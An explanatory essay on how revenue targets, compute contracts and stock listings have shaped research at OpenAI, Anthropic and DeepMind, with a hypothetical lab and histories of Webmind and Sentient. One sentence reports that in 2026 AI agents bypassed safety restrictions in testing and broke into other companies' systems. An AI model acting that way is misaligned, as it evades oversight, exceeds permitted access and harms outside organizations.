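# How revenue targets have changed research at organizations founded to build general AI

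## What AGI labs set out to do, and how to tell whether revenue changed it

In November 2026 OpenAI broke up its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. OpenAI said that its general-purpose models had proved able to control robots directly, while Shao (2026) noted in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the company was also under pressure to control costs before a possible sale of shares to the public. Both explanations are plausible, and choosing between them is a small example of the larger problem of telling, from the outside, how far the need to sell products has changed what researchers study at organizations founded to build general AI.

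Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most of the intellectual or economically valuable work that people do. Organizations define it differently. OpenAI (2024) defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", while DeepMind, the British lab that Google bought in 2014, has usually described it in terms of intelligence. An AGI lab is an organization whose stated purpose is to build AGI, regardless of what it sells in the meantime.

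Capability research makes models more capable, while safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes alignment (getting models to act as people intend), testing for dangerous abilities, and interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model). OpenAI (2019), then about 100 people, had a department for each kind of research, plus one for policy. The two kinds overlap. Some of the most effective ways of controlling today's chatbots came from people who were worried about far more powerful systems, as Goldman (2024) points out in *Exodus at OpenAI*, so safety research has also helped make products fit to sell.

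Both kinds of research need compute, the computing power of AI chips, and so does inference, which is running a finished model to answer users. The rest of a lab's compute goes to research and development. Only a minority of that goes to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The remainder goes to experiments, machine-written training data and unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch calculated the inference figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a gross margin of 40 percent, which leaves 60 percent of revenue as the cost of serving customers.

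A revenue target is a level of sales that a lab has promised investors, agreed to in a contract or set as an internal goal. Labs often report sales as a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This can be much higher than the revenue a lab received over the year. For example, a lab whose monthly sales climb evenly from $10 million in January to $50 million in December takes in $360 million that year but ends it with a run rate of $600 million.

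### Founding aims

DeepMind began in 2010 with what Google DeepMind now describes as "an interdisciplinary approach to building general AI systems". The Times Magazine gave its mission as "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else." *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (Hassabis, 2019), the co-founder's own account, describes the aim as "understanding and recreating intelligence itself". All of these date from after the sale to Google. *Google buys AI start-up for US$600+ million* (Collins, 2014) quotes an older wording, copied from DeepMind's website when news of the sale broke. The company promised "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and said its first commercial applications were "in simulations, e-commerce and games". DeepMind was a business from early on, so a purely academic past is the wrong baseline for judging its later conduct.

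OpenAI started as a nonprofit without a business. Its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the announcement with that wording the day it was published, but the copy on OpenAI's own site omits "safely".

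Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" (Anthropic, 2021). It aimed to make the research advances needed for "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then to deploy those systems in a way that benefits people. It expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", so it planned to release products but had not said when. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Its 2021 certificate states that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). All three organizations have since changed some of their wording.

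### Why donations stopped being enough

OpenAI's founders at first thought that progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. Donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Their view changed as the most advanced systems kept using more compute and large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, kept improving as they grew. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI. By its own account, it received $137 million in cash donations during its nonprofit years and at least another $100 million or so in credits and discounts from cloud companies, together about 2.4 percent of that estimate.

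The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) comes from a conference remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. For comparison, the article cites the charity United Way, which says it raises $4.6 billion a year. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024), an OpenAI speaker also cited the need for capital, telling a Stanford audience that staying a nonprofit would have been preferable. The speaker explained that large neural networks need data centres, and that most of the money AI start-ups raise goes straight to the cloud companies that own those centres.

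DeepMind had faced the problem earlier and on a smaller scale. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history of the lab, *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, partly because of the expense, and that Hassabis, who disliked fundraising, resigned himself to selling to Google. Anthropic never tried to rely on donations. It raised $124 million from investors in its first round, and then $580 million, which it earmarked for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that need a lot of compute.

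It is not certain that the labs needed this much money. The $10 billion estimate comes from a post in which OpenAI argued for a legal structure that its investors wanted, and it assumes that OpenAI itself had to build AGI, by the most expensive route known. A lab that chose to study smaller models could have operated on less. Still, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all turned to outside capital despite their different legal forms, so it is hard to attribute the need for money entirely to one company's ambitions.

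The order of events also matters. OpenAI first bet on scale for scientific reasons, then brought in investors to cover the cost. In March 2019 it was still "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. By 2020, by its own account, it had to show that its technology could earn money before then in order to raise more capital, "so we built our first product".

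### What counts as a research agenda

A lab's mission statement and its work can change independently. Its research agenda is the set of questions it actually works on, which outsiders can infer, imperfectly, from how it allocates compute and staff and from what it publishes.

Compute is the best of these signs because projects can't proceed without chips, but labs seldom publish how they divide it. To estimate how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending, Epoch AI had to combine press reports of the total with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The word "research" can also be ambiguous. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cited ten current and former employees in reporting that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational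 research still took "the majority of our compute and investment". Both statements can be true if the research Chen had in mind includes work on those same language models. Compute budgets also change quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so a project there could lose half its share and still end up with more chips.

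Headcounts are easier to get, usually from people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of future AGI remained in August 2024. He also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, which a count by team would usually miss. This difficulty came up again in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

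Anyone can count the papers a lab publishes, and DeepMind was publishing hundreds a year in 2019, according to Hassabis. But a drop in papers is good evidence of a changed agenda only when compute or staff moved as well, because a lab can keep studying a question without publishing the results. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on attempts to publish research about the risks of AGI.

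### Telling revenue from its rivals

A change in a lab's research agenda counts as driven by revenue only if it meets three conditions. First, the change follows a commercial commitment, such as a contract, a promise to investors or an internal sales goal. Second, insiders or internal documents link the change to that commitment. Third, other explanations fit the facts less well.

Timing alone is weak evidence that revenue changed a lab's research, because a large lab has nearly always made a recent promise to someone. Statements from inside the lab that link the two are stronger evidence. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. A week later, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video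 app. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but it concerns a product rather than research. OpenAI said Sora's researchers would continue simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

Of the explanations other than revenue, labs most readily offer a changed scientific judgment about what works, and sometimes they are right. OpenAI wound down one robotics team in 2020, when it had almost nothing to sell, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to AGI through other methods. The company again had a technical reason for the 2026 closure. Researchers had connected its GPT-6 Astra model to robots and got surprisingly good results, and Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that he took the closure as a sign that OpenAI saw robotics as "no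 longer a special problem". OpenAI was also under cost pressure, with reported operating losses of $10.9 billion in a single quarter, but no insider in Shao's account connects that pressure to the robotics decision. On this evidence, the closure does not count as driven by revenue.

Competition for technical leadership is harder to separate from the pursuit of revenue. People at a lab may want the best model for prestige, for recruiting, or because they think it matters who builds AGI first, and they would want it even if the lab had no customers. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after a new Google model had beaten OpenAI's on independent benchmarks. Google was competing with OpenAI for users as well as benchmark scores, so either motive could explain the episode. Checking whether a lab also spends heavily on abilities that few people pay for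 would help to tell the two motives apart.

The last two items on the list are personal disputes and the ordinary growth of a company. A lab that grows from 100 people to thousands hires engineers, lawyers and salespeople, so researchers become a smaller share of the staff even if none leave. It also adds procedures. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, now apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they would at other large technology companies.

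Real cases mix these causes. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him told The Irish Times that the leadership had refused him more compute and staff, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. The newspaper reported the dispute in the context of OpenAI's need to earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation, and quoted a former employee on the race to have the best model every quarter. This evidence is too weak to attribute Tworek's departure to revenue. There was also a broader complaint that researchers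 outside language models often had their requests for compute refused or cut too low to be useful. Revenue is more likely to be the cause there, because the complaint concerns many projects and one quarrel cannot explain it.

The third condition may cause the test to understate revenue's influence. Kokotajlo argued that what passes for a reasonable view inside a lab depends partly on "the incentives that the people are under". If he is right, a scientific judgment in favour of the profitable line of research is not fully independent of the profit. Labs also control most of the documents, so the test will probably miss some real effects. If a change fails the test, revenue's role in it remains unproved. The second condition could lead the test to overstate that role, because the insiders who talk are often the ones who left unhappy.

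Some invented numbers show how the test works. Marlow is a lab that begins with long-range research and later sells a chatbot.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for long-range research | $60 million | $80 million |
| Compute for research on the chatbot's models | $20 million | $120 million |
| Compute for inference | $20 million | $200 million |
| Long-range researchers, out of all staff | 60 of 200 | 45 of 600 |
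| Papers published | 40 | 15 |

Long-range research at Marlow fell from 60 to 20 percent of all compute. Much of that fall came from growth in inference, which rises with the number of users whatever the researchers do. Excluding inference, the share fell from 75 to 40 percent. Spending on long-range research grew by a third, though fifteen fewer people worked on it. Marlow's agenda did change, but by less than the drop from 60 to 20 percent suggests.

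Suppose that in March of year 2 Marlow promised investors $500 million in annual sales. In May it told team leaders in a memo that new chips would go only to work that helped meet this target, and in June it began to change how it divided its compute. The long-range experiments were going well, no competitor had pulled ahead, and nobody had quarrelled. Company growth could explain why researchers made up a smaller share of the staff, but not why there were fifteen fewer of them. The change therefore counts as driven by revenue.

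Suppose instead that in January, two months before the promise, an ordinary language model matched the long-range team's best system at a tenth of the cost, and the compute began to shift in February. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the change would no longer count as an effect of revenue, because it began before the promise and the research result explains it. If the shift did come in June, but no memo surfaced and no insider talked, nobody outside Marlow could tell whether revenue or the science had caused it.

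## How investment turns into revenue targets

Real labs tend to commit to revenue targets gradually, through their computing bills, and may never write the target down in one place. The imaginary lab Marlow, by contrast, made a promise to its investors on a particular day in March that it would reach $500 million in sales.

Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show why a lab signs long contracts for compute. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute ordered years ahead, according to the filing quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That expense, plus $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, turned an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter into an operating loss of $567 million. A lab that expects to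 grow therefore has good reason to order early, and the sellers want a guarantee in return. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) counts seven compute contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent of that, so it must pay for that share whether or not it uses the chips.

In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, a little over 1 percent of what it has agreed to spend. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", because otherwise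 it could not generate the cash to meet its commitments. It now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. So far the customers' freedom to leave has done little harm. Rijo gives a retention figure of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

A lab has to pay for most of its compute before it makes the sales that are supposed to cover the bill, so it sells shares to raise the money. The share price implies a value for the whole company, and that value implies a level of sales. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates that level by assuming a company is worth 10 to 15 times its yearly sales. On that basis, a lab worth $1 trillion should be selling $67 billion to $100 billion a year, and OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, should be selling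 $57 billion to $85 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was heading for annualized revenue of more than $40 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026). The implied target is only approximate, because the multiple is a convention and investors pay more for a company that is growing fast.

Labs sometimes give investors specific revenue forecasts. By late 2025 Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion, had told investors that its revenue run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, was $68 billion, so it had nearly reached that figure more than a year early. But by then it had also taken on far larger commitments, and its valuation was about to reach eight times its late-2025 level. OpenAI gave its investors more aggressive forecasts and signed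 its compute deals on the assumption that it would soon earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

Some investors in AI labs also sell them compute. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares. It also provides a credit facility that Anthropic can draw on as Amazon delivers compute and that expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes the cloud companies as "essentially financing their customer". The lab spends this money on more compute and then needs revenue to cover the cost.

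### OpenAI's terms, from capped returns to ordinary shares

OpenAI at first tried to raise money from investors without taking on the usual obligations to them. When it announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps in later rounds. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so.

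The cap was a weaker protection than it sounds, because below the limit an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to these investors as to any other shareholder. It only determined who would keep the proceeds of an enormous success. The warning probably did more for research, since it left investors little ground for complaint if OpenAI spent everything on experiments. But they were still free not to invest again, and the need for more capital led OpenAI to build its first product in 2020.

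Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its main supplier of compute. OpenAI's published description of its structure excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and left the nonprofit's board to decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company had published the clause, so the wording here comes from that report.

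If the report is right, the contract replaced a scientific milestone with a financial one, which a lucrative enough assistant would meet but a system that outdid every scientist would not if it had few paying uses. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to want very large profits, because they would free its later models from Microsoft's licence. It is much less clear that the clause affected research. The Information's report was about who would own the technology, and did not connect the clause to any decision about what to study.

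The next investors wanted OpenAI to restructure. In October 2024 a group of them put in $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, they could convert the money into debt if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, and disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The $20 billion at stake was more than 80 times what OpenAI had received in cash donations and cloud credits in its nonprofit years. Neither condition set a sales figure, but the investors wanted shares whose value could rise without limit, and anyone who buys such shares at a valuation of $300 billion is counting on sales large enough to justify it.

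OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. It and Microsoft also published the main points of a new agreement. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim to have reached AGI, and the published terms included no profit test. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models made after AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, equal to about six years of OpenAI's sales at the annual rate it was approaching in August 2026.

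The two companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. Conditional funding also returned in a new form in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Of that, $35 billion depended on later conditions, which reportedly included a stock-market listing or the achievement of AGI.

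### What the labs earn and what they owe

OpenAI's sales in the second quarter of 2026 covered about 35 percent of its operating costs, down from 38 percent in the first. The OpenAI figures below are from SiliconANGLE, and the Anthropic figures are from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | OpenAI, April to June 2026 | Anthropic, April to June 2026 | Anthropic, July to September 2026 |
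|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$12.3 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Revenue as a share of operating costs | 35% | 109% | 97% |

Research accounts for most of OpenAI's loss, though share-based pay and the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing also contribute. By 张's figures, OpenAI had about $2.2 billion left in the first quarter after paying to serve its users, and spent $8.6 billion on research and development. Customers therefore covered roughly a quarter of the research budget, and investors had to cover the rest. The argument that sales pay for the research is thus only partly true of OpenAI in 2026, although sales also helped persuade investors to fund the remainder.

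张 puts OpenAI's binding compute commitments at about $665 billion up to 2030 and says OpenAI's internal forecasts show it breaking even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Spread evenly, the commitments would cost about $150 billion a year, nearly four times the annualized revenue OpenAI was approaching in August. A headline in 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026) gives a larger figure, $750 billion, but this is a reported budget, and a company can cut a budget more easily than a contract.

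Anthropic owes more in total, over a longer period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted about $800 billion of commitments in the company's October prospectus, including about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google-designed chips. A week later, Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The stated total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and about six times the $146.6 billion Anthropic had available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September.

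The position is less urgent than those ratios suggest, because the payments stretch over roughly two decades. Divided evenly, $895.4 billion is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, or $39 billion at a yearly rate. Its other operating costs, excluding the donation charge, came to about $23 billion a year. By this rough estimate, Anthropic would come close to breaking even if its sales stayed flat. But the payments will be uneven. The chip leases alone average $32 billion a year for five years, and a fall in sales during that period would be hard to absorb. Fortune quoted Dario Amodei on this danger: "Can you buy so many data centers that you over-leverage yourself?"

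For now, Anthropic takes in more cash than it spends. By Tully's account, its operations produced $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, and about $3.45 billion remained after investment in equipment. Sacra puts operating cash flow at $6.6 billion for the first nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but Parekh explains that $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Cash flow improved because compute spending fell relative to revenue, from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, when Anthropic was renting compute at short notice.

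### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026).

A private company shows its results to a limited group of investors, most of whom cannot easily sell their shares. A listed company in the United States has traditionally had to publish its results every quarter, and disappointed shareholders can sell the same day. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to keep outside shareholders from replacing them, so shareholders put pressure on the company mainly through the share price. A lower price makes raising money more expensive and reduces the pay of employees who hold shares.

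Anthropic experienced this before it listed. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarter-over-quarter growth had slowed from 144 to 47 percent, and Nolan's headline was about the slowdown. Around the time the early third-quarter figures came out, some investors who had been talking about a valuation of $2 trillion were discussing $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, according to Parekh. It is hard to know how seriously managers should take such movements, because Anthropic's market value briefly rose above $2 trillion on the first day of trading even though the business had not changed overnight.

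OpenAI's experience suggests that listing on a stock exchange increases a pressure that private labs already face. Its second-quarter results reached the press within weeks, and CBINEWS reported that some shareholders had expected it to close the gap with Anthropic faster. The company had just dismissed its chief revenue officer, who had been in the job for less than a year, and it had cut the prices of two new models. These business changes do not show that the results altered any research. Listing also gives outsiders more information. Anthropic had to disclose its commitments in a public filing, whereas most of what is known about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks.

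OpenAI's plans to list have moved several times, and the explanations differ. It filed confidentially in June 2026, according to 张. Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman might wait for a higher valuation. In September Altman ruled out 2026, saying the company had work to do on safety and alignment, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). By 1 December OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at no less than $1.4 trillion in September. Investors had shown less interest than it expected. Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but the valuation probably mattered too,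 since the possible delay was reported more than two months before he gave that reason.

### Whether a profitable lab can refuse business

Suppose a customer worth $1 billion a year wants something a lab would rather not provide. If a profitable lab that does not need new investors refuses, it loses the $1 billion, minus what it would have cost to serve the customer. A lab that depends on investment may lose much more. The valuation OpenAI was seeking in December is about 30 times the annualized revenue it was approaching in August. Investors who applied that multiple strictly would value the company at $30 billion less without the customer, perhaps just before it needed to sell more shares. Real investors are less mechanical, but the difference is large enough to matter. The same reasoning applies to a research project that would delay a product.

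By this argument Anthropic should be the freer of the two labs, because it has positive cash flow and remained profitable in the third quarter on its own adjusted measure, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges. But it has already committed much of its future income, and it must pay for much of its compute even if it loses customers. A lab with a modest profit and few fixed costs could turn away a large customer more comfortably. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has been listed for only a few weeks, so nobody has been able to observe whether it would.

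A profitable company also still has to compete. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the core of the business plan in the prospectus as using AI to improve the next generation of AI. He reads Anthropic as claiming that its business will lose to rivals if it fails at this, and as unwilling to slow down alone. Anthropic is thus telling investors that this line of capability research has become a commercial necessity, though many at the company would presumably want to pursue it anyway.

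An unprofitable company can still show restraint. CBINEWS reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused the development of some new models and tightened its monitoring after AI agents bypassed safety restrictions in testing and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI was losing more than $4 billion a month at the time. But the intrusions also exposed it to legal and reputational damage, so the pause is weak evidence of whether it would turn down revenue over a danger that was not yet public.

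## Start-ups in which the product replaced the research

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, small companies often cannot raise enough money to run both a research programme and a business, and they have to choose between them when money runs short. Several companies that aimed to build general or near-general AI have faced this choice. Those of the 1990s to 2010s mostly tried to earn money from financial trading, and those of the 2020s from chatbots and digital assistants.

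### Webmind

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who later helped popularize the term AGI, co-founded the New York company Webmind, originally called Intelligenesis, in 1997. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), he described its task as "creating and commercializing the world's first truly intelligent computer program". The Webmind AI Engine was supposed to be a network of many small programs that would find patterns in data and in one another. Separate modules would handle reasoning, language, learning and motivation, and Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge as they interacted.

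The seed money came from the family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder who had worked as a market analyst on Wall Street, and would last about three months. Nobody expected to finish a thinking machine in that time, so the founders planned to support themselves by using pieces of the unfinished engine to predict financial markets. The idea came from Pazer, who had seen analysts who studied numbers work in separate rooms from those who studied the news, and wanted software that would do both jobs.

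In 1998 the company assumed that its products would run on the AI Engine, and an early version of the engine found correlations between the news and market movements. But Goertzel recounts in *Digital Intuition* that the team then realized a much simpler system could make the same predictions. Similarly, when the team began sorting messages from financial discussion boards, it found that fairly standard techniques worked reasonably well and were easier to tune. Simplifying the products made commercial sense, but it meant that work on them contributed less to the engine.

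In April 1999 the company appointed a successful currency and bond trader, Andy Siciliano, as chief executive. Goertzel said in the announcement that the company needed to "focus our application development on the financial domain right now" while continuing the core AI work (Intelligenesis, 1999). The market predictor was very hard to sell, even with Siciliano's reputation behind it. Potential customers did not believe that a prediction system worked, because they had met too many frauds and too many clever people who had fooled themselves. The company eventually set up a small hedge fund to use the predictor, and moved on to selling software that searched and sorted documents.

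Webmind never abandoned its research, though. It employed 130 people at one point, and about 45 people were still working on the AI Engine in March 2001. Its products didn't earn enough to pay for that work. It had lost many customers in the dot-com crash, and an overseas media company withdrew a promised investment after eight months of negotiation. Part of a replacement funding round then fell through, and Webmind shut down on 2 April.

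The engine also had technical problems. The first version with all its modules working together, finished at the start of 2001, was hundreds of times too slow for the team to teach, and it had hundreds of interacting settings to tune. Goertzel believed it was three-quarters finished. In its bankruptcy notice, Webmind gave mid-2002 as the planned completion date for a system with "true human-level intelligence", which now looks wildly optimistic. More revenue would have given the team more time, but there is little reason to think it would have led to a thinking machine.

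Goertzel later wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as companies that design new chips sometimes do, because research is inefficient and in a business every action is supposed to contribute to profit. But although he cared far more about the research than the business, he also thought Webmind had needed a more attractive product and better marketing, and that it should have hired marketers even if it had to give up a few scientists.

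Several dozen employees kept working without pay after the closure. Goertzel's next company, Novamente, developed a successor to the engine and used parts of it in consulting work for the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's intelligence command, among others. These customers needed fairly simple tools for finding patterns or analysing language. According to Goertzel (2007), in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, none of them wanted to pay for general AI, and the larger project had been spare-time work since 2001. By 2007 it had three full-time staff, and Goertzel estimated that it was about 40 percent complete. In *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) again estimated that his colleagues had implemented about 40 percent of the design. The design had changed in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are not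 evidence of rapid progress.

### The appeal of financial markets

Financial markets suit AI researchers who are short of money. Prices, trading volumes, company accounts and news arrive every day in a form that computers can read. Profit provides a clear score, which is hard to find for something as vague as intelligence. A good predictor can also, in principle, earn money without a sales department.

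Some researchers also see markets as a serious test of general ability. In *Market Prediction as a Task for AGI*, Oswald (2022) proposed a version of the prediction task for AGI systems because it calls for both logic and statistics. The methods he tested included NARS, a reasoning system designed by Pei Wang, who had been Webmind's first paid employee. In *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna, Nazari (2025) argued that markets reward systems that adapt, because markets combine prediction with action under real risk. The point is reasonable, though a trading firm has an obvious interest in persuading AI researchers of it.

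Goertzel went back to markets as chief scientist of Aidyia, which computer scientists and finance professionals founded in Hong Kong in 2011. Aidyia planned to trade American shares using prices, news, social media posts in several languages and economic data, according to Wan's *Hong Kong start-up to bet millions on hedge fund run by artificial*. Its methods included evolutionary computation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Will AI Revolutionize Wall Street?* Evolutionary computation generates many candidate programs, keeps the most successful and combines them to make new ones.

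The evidence that Aidyia aimed to build AGI is weak. A biography of Goertzel in IEET's *Consciousness and Thinking Machines* (2012) calls the company a "financial prediction firm" and lists his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, separately. Aidyia is better described as a trading company that employed an AGI researcher. It still drew effort away from AGI research, because the same biography names Aidyia as the current focus of his work. The company seems to have stopped operating, since Preqin's database entry *Aidyia* describes it in the past tense and lists no funds under its management.

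### Sentient Technologies

Sentient Technologies, founded in about 2007, had far more money. By February 2016 it had raised $143 million, more than any other AI company at the time, according to High (2016) in *Interview With The CEO Of The World's Highest Funded AI Company*. The evidence that it aimed to build AGI is also weak. Its chief executive, Antoine Blondeau, talked about imitating human interaction and letting a machine handle every step of a complex decision, which is ambitious but falls short of a plan to build AI that could do most human work.

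Blondeau told High that Sentient had built a general platform and then decided to make money from it through trading and online shopping. It also worked with MIT, Oxford and the University of Toronto on genomics and intensive care, work he described as less immediately profitable. The company was selling to online retailers before it opened its hedge fund in late 2016, so e-commerce was not just a fallback for when trading failed.

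The fund relied on evolutionary computation. Bloomberg's *AI Hedge Fund Is Said to Liquidate After Less Than Two Years* reports that Sentient used thousands of computers to create trillions of virtual traders, which it called genes. Each gene traded imaginary money in simulations built from historical data. Sentient discarded the genes that lost money and spliced the profitable ones together. It could simulate 1,800 trading days, about seven years, in a few minutes.

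The fund managed less than $100 million, gained 4 percent in 2017 and had made nothing in 2018 by the time Sentient decided to liquidate it that September. Even if it had managed a full $100 million and charged the hedge-fund industry's traditional fees of 2 percent of assets and 20 percent of profits, it would have earned only $2.8 million in 2017, before costs. At that rate Sentient would have needed about 50 years to take in as much as it had raised from investors. Even somewhat better trading could hardly have supported a large research programme.

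In December 2018 the IT services company Cognizant bought some of Sentient's assets, and Sentient co-founder Babak Hodjat joined Cognizant (Cognizant, 2019). In March 2019 a new company, Evolv, took over Ascend, Sentient's software for testing which version of a web page sells the most (PrivSource, *Evolv Technology Solutions Acquires Sentient Ascend*, 2019). Sentient dissolved the same year.

The research on evolution outlasted both the fund and the company. Cognizant (2025) announced that Hodjat's lab had used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models. The method makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them, and moves the model towards those that score best. Cognizant says it needs less training data than reinforcement learning, the usual method, which rewards a model for good answers.

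### Why trading skill stayed narrow

Webmind tried to reuse its market predictor for a closely related task, which was to show people the most worthwhile messages on financial discussion boards. Its first idea was to display the messages the predictor relied on, but this worked badly. A hundred messages insulting Microsoft on the same day might help to forecast the share price, but nobody would want to read them. The predictor had learned what moved prices but not what made a message informative, because trading profitably did not require that.

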